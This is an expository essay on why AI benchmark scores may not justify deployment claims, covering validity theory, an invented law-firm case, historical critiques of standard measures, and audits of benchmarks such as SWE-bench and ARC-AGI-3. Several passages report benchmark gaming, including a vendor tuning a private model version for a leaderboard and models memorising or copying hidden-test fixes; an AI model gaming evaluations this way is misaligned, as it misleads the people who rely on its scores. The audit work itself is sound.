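| It has general scientific reasoning | Support for the construct, including its relations to other abilities |

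The wider the gap between test and claim, the more evidence the claim needs, so even a flawed test can support a modest claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces this approach to three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and what evidence connects the two?

### When two sound studies do not make a chain

A law firm rarely relies on one study. It might combine the developer's score with another team's finding that lawyers catch most of an assistant's mistakes. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Brett Reynolds (2026) argues that a conclusion drawn from both findings may not be well supported, even if each finding is.

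The argument starts with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds first examined on or after that date, so the observations so far can't show which is correct.

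Benchmark results also fit competing descriptions of what a model can do. A model could score 90% because it reasons well about law, because it can answer legal questions when given the texts, or because it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources. We would expect these three models to perform differently once they have to search a database. More questions of the same kind might never distinguish them, but questions without the cases attached could.

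Reynolds writes the principle about combining studies as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

In words, evidence that warrants two inferences separately does not automatically warrant the inference that joins them end to end.

The simplest failure occurs when the studies are about different things. Suppose a model answers 90% of supplied-text questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an assistant's drafts. But the assistant misses a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers have no instructions to search for missing cases. A fifth of the finished memos are then defective, although neither study contains an error. To detect such mismatches, Reynolds suggests recording each study's system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. Here the benchmark measured correct answers and the review study measured invented citations, so the outcomes don't match.

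A less visible failure can occur even when all five match. Suppose two assistants each draft 100 memos for the same requests, and lawyers review all the drafts:

| | Defective drafts | Corrected in review | Defective final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring assistant | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Lower-scoring assistant | 30 | 29 | 1 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which assistant writes fewer defective drafts, and review corrects 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. If that rate applied to both assistants, the higher-scoring one would have 1 defective final memo and the other would have 3, but the reverse happens. Reynolds describes how this could happen. High-scoring systems might mostly omit cases, which reviewers overlook, while low-scoring ones invent citations, which reviewers easily spot.

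If B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo, the correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The benchmark study estimates P(D | B). The review study estimates P(Z | D), which can safely replace P(Z | D, B) only if the score carries no further information about how review will go once the state of the draft is known. In the example it carries a great deal.

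### The legal-research case

Reynolds illustrates the approach with an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario and invented results. The group wants an assistant that searches its database and drafts one-page memos on two topics: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The group tests the complete system, including a lawyer's line-by-line review, on 200 past requests of each type.

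Two lawyers list the controlling cases for each request before the assistant produces anything, so the assistant's search cannot influence their lists. A memo is defective if it cites a source that can't be found, cites a passage that doesn't support the statement it's attached to, or omits a controlling case. The assistant also writes a second draft of each memo after the testers insert similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results.

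The group will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review. It counts a use as supported if the 95% upper limit on the rate is below 3% and no final memo has a citation that leads nowhere. It rejects a use if the lower limit is above 3% or any final memo has such a citation.

| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported (upper limit 2.35%) |
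| Same, with irrelevant cases | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved (upper limit 3.11%) |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected (lower limit 5.90%) |
| Same, with irrelevant cases | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected (lower limit 8.41%) |

The group could use the assistant for termination clauses, with the same review and software version. It would have no grounds for using the assistant on notice periods, even though both topics fall under employment law and the model's benchmark score is the same for both.

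None of this shows that the benchmark score predicted anything. The study covers one assistant with one score, so the score cannot explain why some requests went well and others badly. Reynolds uses the term "replacement" because the group's own test takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. As a real example of the gap, Reynolds cites Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in over 17% of queries to legal tools that vendors had advertised as hallucination-free.

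### Whether this adds anything to Kane

A follower of Kane could reply that his theory already covers all of this, because he wanted evaluators to judge the coherence and completeness of the whole argument, and a complete argument would include the assumption that review works equally well for every assistant. Reynolds agrees that the principle fills no gap in Kane's theory. The paper defends the principle on the grounds that Kane's advice about weak links assumes the evidence is already connected, whereas AI developers, vendors and customers often produce their evidence separately and someone combines it later. Evaluators then need to check whether the pieces connect before asking how strong each one is.

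That makes the contribution more a procedure than a new theory, and its value depends on whether evaluators who use it catch more mistakes. Reynolds has not tested this and calls for a study that does. The five-part record would help with mismatched studies, since comparing two records is mostly clerical. It would not have exposed the reversal in the two-assistant example, because the records match there. To find it, someone would have to suspect that reviewers miss omitted cases and then check each assistant separately. The developer can help by releasing results for individual items.

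### Whether prediction could be enough

One view is that a law firm can choose an assistant by its test score if higher-scoring assistants reliably leave fewer defects in the firm's memos, whether the test measures legal reasoning, careful reading or something nobody has named. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen defended a position of this kind in 2007, arguing that researchers who treat every question about a test as one of construct validity risk undervaluing its practical usefulness. Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow them. On this view, a mathematics-olympiad score that reliably predicts results on textbook algebra is valid for predicting those results, even if experts disagree about what mathematical reasoning is.

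Results from psychological tests support the emphasis on prediction. Jung and colleagues (2026), whose results Reynolds reports, gave language models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. Scores for sexism and racism rose together, with a correlation of 0.47, as psychological theory predicts. But the test scores did not rank the models in the same order as their behavior in matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. An evaluator who checked only whether the tests agreed with one another would have missed this.

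Predictive evidence therefore seems sufficient for a narrow claim about systems and tasks like those in the study. But collecting it takes a lot of work, and it covers less than a buyer usually wants. To establish that the score predicts defects, the firm must run several assistants on the same requests and count the defects, and by then it already knows which assistant is best. The score saves work only for assistants the firm hasn't tried, and for those the firm has to assume that the relation still holds. This is Goodman's puzzle again, because the firm's data fit both the rule that higher-scoring assistants produce fewer defects and the rule that they do so until developers start training for the test. An explanation of why the score predicts defects would help the firm judge which changes might break the relation.

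A better account of what scores reflect may also improve prediction. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that a statistical model combining factor analysis with the effect of model size predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. The study did not test whether the statistical model could predict failures in use.

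Freiesleben bases the case for theory on what people take words to mean. When people hear that a model reasons well, they expect the same things they would of a person who reasons well, such as competence with complicated legal cases and a decent memory. A developer who uses the word invites those expectations and needs evidence that the model meets them. Freiesleben thinks Kane's approach helps too little here because it focuses on the inferences people draw from a score and includes comparatively little about what reasoning is.

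Freiesleben's remedy is Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable things. For reasoning, he would start with an established theory of human abilities in which reasoning consists of tasks such as completing sequences and solving syllogisms, and correlates with working memory. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check it across many models. The score should rise with working memory and show no relation to emotional intelligence. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

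The proposal's weakness, which he acknowledges, is that the theory describes people, and abilities that go together in people may not do so in language models. Researchers could also keep revising the map until it matched their data. But giving fifty tests to one model is far easier than giving them to one person, so researchers can check the predicted relations much more thoroughly than psychologists can.

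Freiesleben and the defenders of prediction disagree less about deployment than about how to describe scores. He agrees that anyone who uses a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms must check that the score correlates strongly with skill at that task. A developer who advertises legal reasoning needs a theory of it, but a law firm does not if it claims only that higher-scoring assistants have produced fewer defective memos on its own requests. Reynolds adds that even a well-supported theory would not show whether the model keeps this ability when it has to search a database, or whether lawyers notice its mistakes. The firm would still have to examine finished memos to find out.

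## Standard measures as simplifications of complex systems

The law firm's problem, a standard number that leaves out what matters in a particular place, is much older than AI. Historians and sociologists have described it in forests, dams and accounting, and statisticians have measured it in schools and hospitals. Some of the measures they studied never covered what went wrong, while others worked well until people began trying to score better on them. Critics of benchmarks often treat these as the same problem, although they need different remedies.

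### The forest and the timber tables

*Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, opens with the best-known case. Scott writes that early modern European rulers saw their forests mainly as a source of revenue, so officials reduced each forest to roughly one figure, the yearly revenue from its timber. The figure left out the leaves villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and nearly every plant and animal the crown could not sell or hunt.

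In the late eighteenth century, with wood running short, foresters in Prussia and Saxony tried to estimate their timber more accurately. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants across a surveyed plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then counted the trees by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. The plot was meant to be representative, so foresters could use it to estimate the timber in the whole forest. Mathematicians added tables giving the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size.

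The foresters then went from counting trees to planting forests that were easier to count, clearing the underbrush and replacing mixed woods with straight rows of spruce or pine, all of one age. They wanted what Scott calls legibility, which meant that officials could count and manage a forest from an office, using tables and maps. The first generation of trees, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, and foresters around the world copied the method.

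The second generation of spruce grew badly. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its production over two or three generations. The first generation had apparently grown so well partly because it was using up soil that the old mixed forest had built. The foresters had also cleared away the dead wood and undergrowth that helped renew that soil. Trees of one species and age were also more vulnerable to storms and pests.

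Villagers lost their grazing, food and medicines as soon as spruce replaced the old woods. Timber tables would never have shown that loss because they covered only timber. They could show the later decline in timber, but only about a century after the planting that caused it.

### What the clerks knew

Scott contrasts the official's tables with what the Greeks called *mētis*, the practical skill that people acquire by handling situations that are similar but never quite the same. One of his examples is riding a bicycle, which a beginner could hardly learn from written instructions. He also argues that formal schemes always depend on informal practices that the schemes' designers do not recognise and could not create.

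An experienced billing clerk at the electricity supplier would know that "accepted" means something different for a prepayment meter. If every clerk knew this, perhaps nobody wrote it down, in which case it would be missing from both the assistant's instructions and a test based on the written procedures. The clerks had been making up for a flaw in the software, and the supplier found this out only when an assistant took over their work.

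Scott says he is making no general case against planning or bureaucracy. His target is planning that excludes this kind of knowledge.

### Why distrust favours numbers

Institutions often choose numbers even when their own experts know more than the numbers show. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues that this comes from weakness, because professions adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants protested that standard figures often mislead without expert interpretation. Regulators insisted on standard categories anyway because they feared that investors would lose confidence in the accounts.

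Porter's longest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise it. Electricity companies and railways, which resented competition from public dams and canals, attacked the Corps's figures at hearings and forced it to explain its methods. The Corps then fought with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over the Kings River in California, where the balance between irrigation and flood control was supposed to decide which of them built a large dam. Each agency had its own method of calculating benefits, and the two methods gave contradictory results. The political fight lasted more than a decade and helped push the government towards uniform methods.

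AI buyers have similar reasons for distrust. A vendor's engineers may know exactly where their model fails, but they also want to sell it, so an outsider's fixed test is more credible. However, a tester who follows the rules cannot add what they know about the buyer's work. Porter's history explains why people accept such numbers, but it doesn't settle whether the numbers are good, since an institution can adopt an accurate measure for purely political reasons.

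Putting different things on a common scale has its own drawback, because it turns differences of kind into differences of amount and so implies that enough of one thing makes up for the loss of another. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this practice commensuration in 1998, as Mennicken and Espeland (2019) recount in *What's New with Numbers*. Some people reject the idea that a loss can be made up this way. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation, where residents objected to the land being priced at all.

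The electricity supplier does something similar if it gives its assistant a single quality score, because enough quick answers about house moves will then offset a household left without heating. Different weights would only change how many quick answers that takes. Mennicken and Espeland add that indices built from other measures tend to be used far from the people who made them and to suggest a precision they may not have.

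### League tables

People who accept a measure may still be unable to rank anyone by it. In the 1990s the British government published school examination results as league tables. In *League tables and their limitations* (1996), the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter calculated how many differences between schools were larger than chance would produce.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter began with one local authority, where an average of 44 students per school took A-levels, the exams at the end of secondary school. Two schools did clearly worse than the handful at the top, but the researchers could not separate any other pair using the data. When they looked at how much each school had changed from one year to the next, they could not separate any of the schools.

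Schools also admit different students. In a larger set of 325 schools and colleges, the correlation between raw results and results adjusted for students' earlier exam results was only 0.59. Some schools with poor raw results were doing well with the students they had. The adjustment made the comparison fairer, but about two thirds of all pairs of schools still could not be told apart, so the results were not precise enough for a ranking.

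New York State published a similar table of heart surgeons, using the formula

adjusted death rate = observed rate ÷ expected rate × 2.99%

where the expected rate depends on how ill a surgeon's patients were and 2.99% is the state average. One surgeon lost 2.11% of patients and another 1.57%. But the first had sicker patients, with an expected rate of 4.11% against 2.50%, so the adjusted rates were 1.54% and 1.88% and the order reversed. Neither order is secure, because the 95% intervals ran from 0.56% to 3.34% and from 0.75% to 3.87%. In one year 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other. Critics blamed the risk adjustment, while Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement inevitable among surgeons of broadly similar performance.

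Marshall and Spiegelhalter's *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* likewise calls institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" and warns that small clinics may get undeserved blame or credit. Both papers suggest a more modest use for the figures, picking out a few institutions for closer examination.

Every system answers the same benchmark items, so there are no differences in intake to adjust for, and comparisons are more precise. Suppose two models answer 375 and 390 of 500 items correctly. If these scores came from separate samples, like the students of two schools, the 3-point gap would have a standard error of 2.7 points and could easily be chance. But if the models differ on only 35 items, and the higher-scoring one is right on 25 of those, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the gap is probably real for items of this kind. Models with closer scores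 may still swap places on a new set of items.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

After New York introduced its programme, hospitals' reports of congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% of heart patients in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. The condition is a risk factor, so recording it raises a surgeon's expected death rate and lowers the adjusted one. If 2.5% of a surgeon's patients die and the expected rate rises from 2.5% to 3%, the adjusted rate falls from 2.99% to 2.49%, though no patient is better off. Some of the increase in reports may have come from more careful records, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter present it as an obvious example of gaming.

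Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe this kind of response. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. For example, a school that drills its pupils for an exam may teach them less of everything else, in addition to making the exam results misleading.

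The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, though Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) credits it to Goodhart. Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws describe tendencies, and neither predicts how quickly a particular benchmark will become misleading or whether it will become useless.

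A benchmark that omits prepayment meters misses the supplier's failure from the day of its release, before any developer has reacted to it. Adding items about these meters would fix that. New items help less when developers are training for the benchmark, because they can train for those too. To tell omission from optimisation, the supplier would need the scores and failure rates of several generations of models on the same work. If higher scores never went with fewer false confirmations, the benchmark probably omitted something. If they once did and no longer do, optimisation is a likely cause, provided the supplier's customers and software have not changed in the meantime.

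Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is a documented case of optimisation. Meta reported a score of 1417 from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, placing the model second. But Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it released a different version to the public. The public version came 32nd when LMArena, which ran the site, tested it. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have been clearer about the difference.

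*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 versions privately on the Arena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions inflates the score even without any tuning. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so part of any such gain would be genuine. The high rank did not carry over to the model people could use, but both ranks came from the same kind of vote, so the episode is not evidence about failures in deployment.

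Microsoft's article makes the broader claim that benchmark scores are improving faster than real-world results because developers train on tasks of the same format. The mechanism is plausible, but the article supports it only with a sketch of two diverging lines and no data. The article also says that a score carries no information about an untested use. Its later advice to rule out models with very low scores is sensible, but assumes that scores do carry some information.

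### In defence of simple measures

Scott accepts that almost any analysis requires some abstraction, and Porter describes what taxation would be like without it. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or let wise officials decide what each person owes. Porter concedes that the officials might do better than the tax code, but their decisions would vary from place to place and people would soon suspect abuse. People can challenge a published score by rerunning the calculation, which is harder to do with an expert's impression. Whether publishing scores improves anything is less certain. In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) reviewed the use of league tables in education and found a lack of good evidence about them.

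Local judgement is also prone to mistakes, often more so than standard measures. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes. The formulas did about as well or better in all but one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, with clinicians clearly ahead in only a small minority. People are also less consistent than formulas, which always give the same answer to the same facts.

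This is good reason to distrust a manager who picks an assistant after an impressive demonstration, but much less reason to trust a leaderboard. Researchers checked the formulas in Meehl's studies against the outcomes they were meant to predict, but nobody has checked a general benchmark score against false confirmations at the electricity supplier. Meehl also allowed for rare facts that a formula omits. In his example, a man's habits suggest that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The clerk knows facts of this kind about prepayment meters. The supplier can turn them into test items and count the results, which uses local knowledge without relying on anyone's overall impression.

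Another weakness is Scott's choice of cases. The subtitle of *Seeing Like a State* refers to schemes that "have failed", and the publisher describes the book as an analysis of disasters. Failures can show how simplification does harm but not how often, because other simplifications, such as a census or a uniform system of weights, may work well. Scott does not claim that simplification is enough to cause a disaster. He blames the worst disasters on a combination of ambitious planners, a state with the power to impose their plans and a society too weak to resist.

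### From forests to benchmarks

AI benchmarks mostly lack that combination. German villagers could not opt out of the spruce, while a company can ignore a leaderboard and run its own tests. Its employees may have less choice. Microsoft's article describes managers who impose the highest-scoring model on a team without trying it on the team's work. Foresters also waited about a century to learn of the problem, but a company that reads its logs can find a fault within weeks. By then it may have moved to a newer model and would have to check whether the fault is still there.

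The comparison with benchmarks holds best for how officials chose what to count. The foresters counted what brought in revenue, and benchmark designers tend to count what a program can grade automatically, so users with other concerns have no reason to assume that the score covers those concerns. The pressure to optimise is also similar, since high scores bring developers customers much as low death rates bring surgeons patients.

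The harm from reshaping the world to suit a measure applies less clearly to the supplier. Making the forest uniform destroyed things that the trees needed. The supplier could make its billing software more uniform by having it return "pending" whenever a clerk still has to approve a plan, which would make the system slightly more legible and probably prevent most of the false confirmations.

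## Audits of how benchmarks are built and scored

Researchers can audit a benchmark by reading the paper that introduced it, checking each of its items, and rerunning the scoring software to see whether they get the same score. An audit can show that a claim lacks support, or that a score depends on a setting few readers know about. It can sometimes also show whether a score is likely to be too high or too low, but it cannot count failures in deployment because it does not observe people using the systems.

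### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models cut these to 2,189. A small language model then screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, one expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its designers made.

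| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers counted fairly weak evidence toward the 53.4%, such as designers suggesting that their test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The comparison with a more realistic setting is probably the most relevant to a buyer, but fewer than a third of the papers made one. Only 16.0% of the papers help readers judge whether a two-point lead is due to chance. The definitions are also weaker than they look, because almost half concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness.

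These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two experts agreed about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that buyers see most often. And a benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't argue for its validity.

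Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, explain any reuse of old data, check whether models have already seen the items, use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. It can be hard to tell whether items are representative. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers, which a customer's problem is quite likely to contain.

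### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a problem report from an open-source project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI had engineers review the tasks before it released the set of 500 in 2024, but many faults remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

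In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too strict. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests were most likely to turn up. The 82 tasks with faulty tests make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A model that passed everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower, which left little room for honest improvement to raise the score.

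OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks needed a parameter that the description did not require, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for at least some tasks.

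Tests that reject correct answers make scores too low, while items seen in training make them too high. These errors don't simply cancel out, because faulty tests can reward memorization. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that writes a good fix will usually fail unless it has memorized the original one. A weaker model can therefore rank first.

OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. The audit supports a weaker claim, because it doesn't establish how many points models gained through memorization. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also mentions a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make OpenAI's rivals look better. However, OpenAI reported contamination in its own model first.

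Contamination is hard to measure. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the knowledge test MMLU and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They also had a language model replace key terms in 100 other questions with indirect descriptions. The average accuracy of six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The models could have memorised the original questions, or the rewording could have made the questions harder. Reddy and Karmakar calculated their estimate that contamination adds 3 to 5 points from a formula with a fixed multiplier, rather than measuring it.

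OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In that audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

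Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, according to the AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Lax tests can't fully explain the high scores, though. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It presumably guessed or remembered what some of the hidden tests required, unless the auditors were too harsh. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' own histories.

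A company would use much of the code that overly strict tests reject, so these tests can make a system look worse than it would be in deployment, while lax tests can make it look better. Neither audit examined whether the projects' maintainers would have accepted the code, and even a perfect set of tests might not show that.

Errors in an answer key can affect scores more than rankings. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that often take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all the models but their ranking stayed similar.

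Suppose that a model can solve a share p of the problems and that the key is wrong for a share e, whichever model is answering. If no model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, then

expected score = p(1 − e)

If e is 30%, models that should score 90% and 80% would score 63% and 56%. Their order stays the same, but both scores are far too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. A buyer could have used the old FrontierMath scores to compare models, but would have underestimated how much difficult mathematics each could do.

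### One set of questions, two scores

Even with sound items, the scoring software can change a result more than a new generation of models would. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all, by running ten models on them. They found 15 recurring faults, spread across the choice of items, the prompts, the settings for generating answers, the marking and the averaging. Some of the changes in score were enormous:

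| Model and test | Score | Alternative score | Difference in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% | 86.6% | Written answers, or probabilities of the options |
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9% | 59.2% | Written answers, or probabilities of the options |
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% | Answer limit of 5 tokens, or 16 |
| Gemma-4, a CTI-Bench task | 100% | 0.2% | Unreadable answers left out, or counted as wrong |

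One way to score RedSage-Bench, a multiple-choice test, is to have a program extract the chosen letter from the model's written reply. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and take the most probable one as its answer. Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 40 points under the first method and loses by 27 under the second. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. Written replies are closer to what a chat assistant does, but the program can miss a correct answer because of an unexpected format, even though a customer could often understand it.

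The other two cases are plain mistakes. SecEval limited answers to five tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), but the provider's service required a limit of at least 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model's 0.3% score came from stray letters in the error messages. On the CTI-Bench task, the program could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the scoring rule ignored the other 998.

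Anyone who saw a leading model score 0.3% would suspect the test. A score of 45.7% is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model, so a buyer would have no reason to question the scoring.

When Berriche and colleagues reran all eight benchmarks with the same prompts, settings and marking wherever the tests allowed it, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the computer-security part of MMLU, the old and new rankings correlated at −0.47, so models near the top tended to move down. All four models that specialised in cybersecurity fell between three and seven places on that test. A security team that had chosen one of them for its original rank might have chosen differently using the new ranking.

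The new rankings may not be right, since some of the standard settings are open to dispute. Berriche and colleagues also say they studied reliability, not validity. A benchmark could give the same score every time and still have little to do with a security team's work.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

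Those two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but that explains almost none of the gap. With reasoning set to maximum in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% in Standard and 98.6% in Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in Provider Adapter, well above its best result in Standard. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the other run.

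ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that every company's model plays under the same minimal conditions. OpenAI objects that those conditions differ from the ones in its products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and its earliest moves once the history grew too long. Enabling two settings that fixed these problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already use both settings, so the official test understated how well the model performs in those products.

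A buyer might not be using those products. If the electricity supplier built its assistant on software that discards earlier reasoning, the lower score could be the better guide to how well the model keeps track of a long chat. Each harness measures something different, so comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the source of a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which the outlet had itself published. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, not 99.9%.

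Changing the harness can also reverse the order of two models. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four models with four harnesses and ran every task four times. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in the Codex CLI harness but lost by 32% to 63% in OpenCode. OpenCode did best across the models overall, but Qwen3.6 did slightly better in Codex CLI.

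Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often a run ended normally and left something that the benchmark could grade, whether or not it was correct. The results for Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a test of office work that spans several simulated days, were:

| Harness | Average score (out of 100) | Runs that ended normally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53% |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100% |
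| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99% |

The two harnesses that almost never crashed had by far the worst scores, so someone who monitored only crashes and error messages would have picked one of them. This monitoring would also miss the supplier's false confirmations, because those chats end without an error.

The cause of the low scores is only partly clear. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs and 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs, the model's reasoning described a next step, but the model then produced neither an action nor any text. The other runs in the same harness scored less than 1.3 points higher, so something else must account for most of the gap of nearly 60 points.

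### What the label covers

A benchmark can also cover less than its name implies. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking whether existing benchmarks test a particular use. The user describes the intended use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions about it. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark collections for similar ones, and a second check removes those that are clearly off topic.

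A search for programming in Go found far fewer relevant items than a search for programming in Python. A high score for "programming" may therefore mostly reflect ability in Python, which is little help to a company that writes its software in Go. The Hindu_Knowledge test covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of spiritual texts. Diddee and colleagues warn that a poetry benchmark might likewise leave out haiku.

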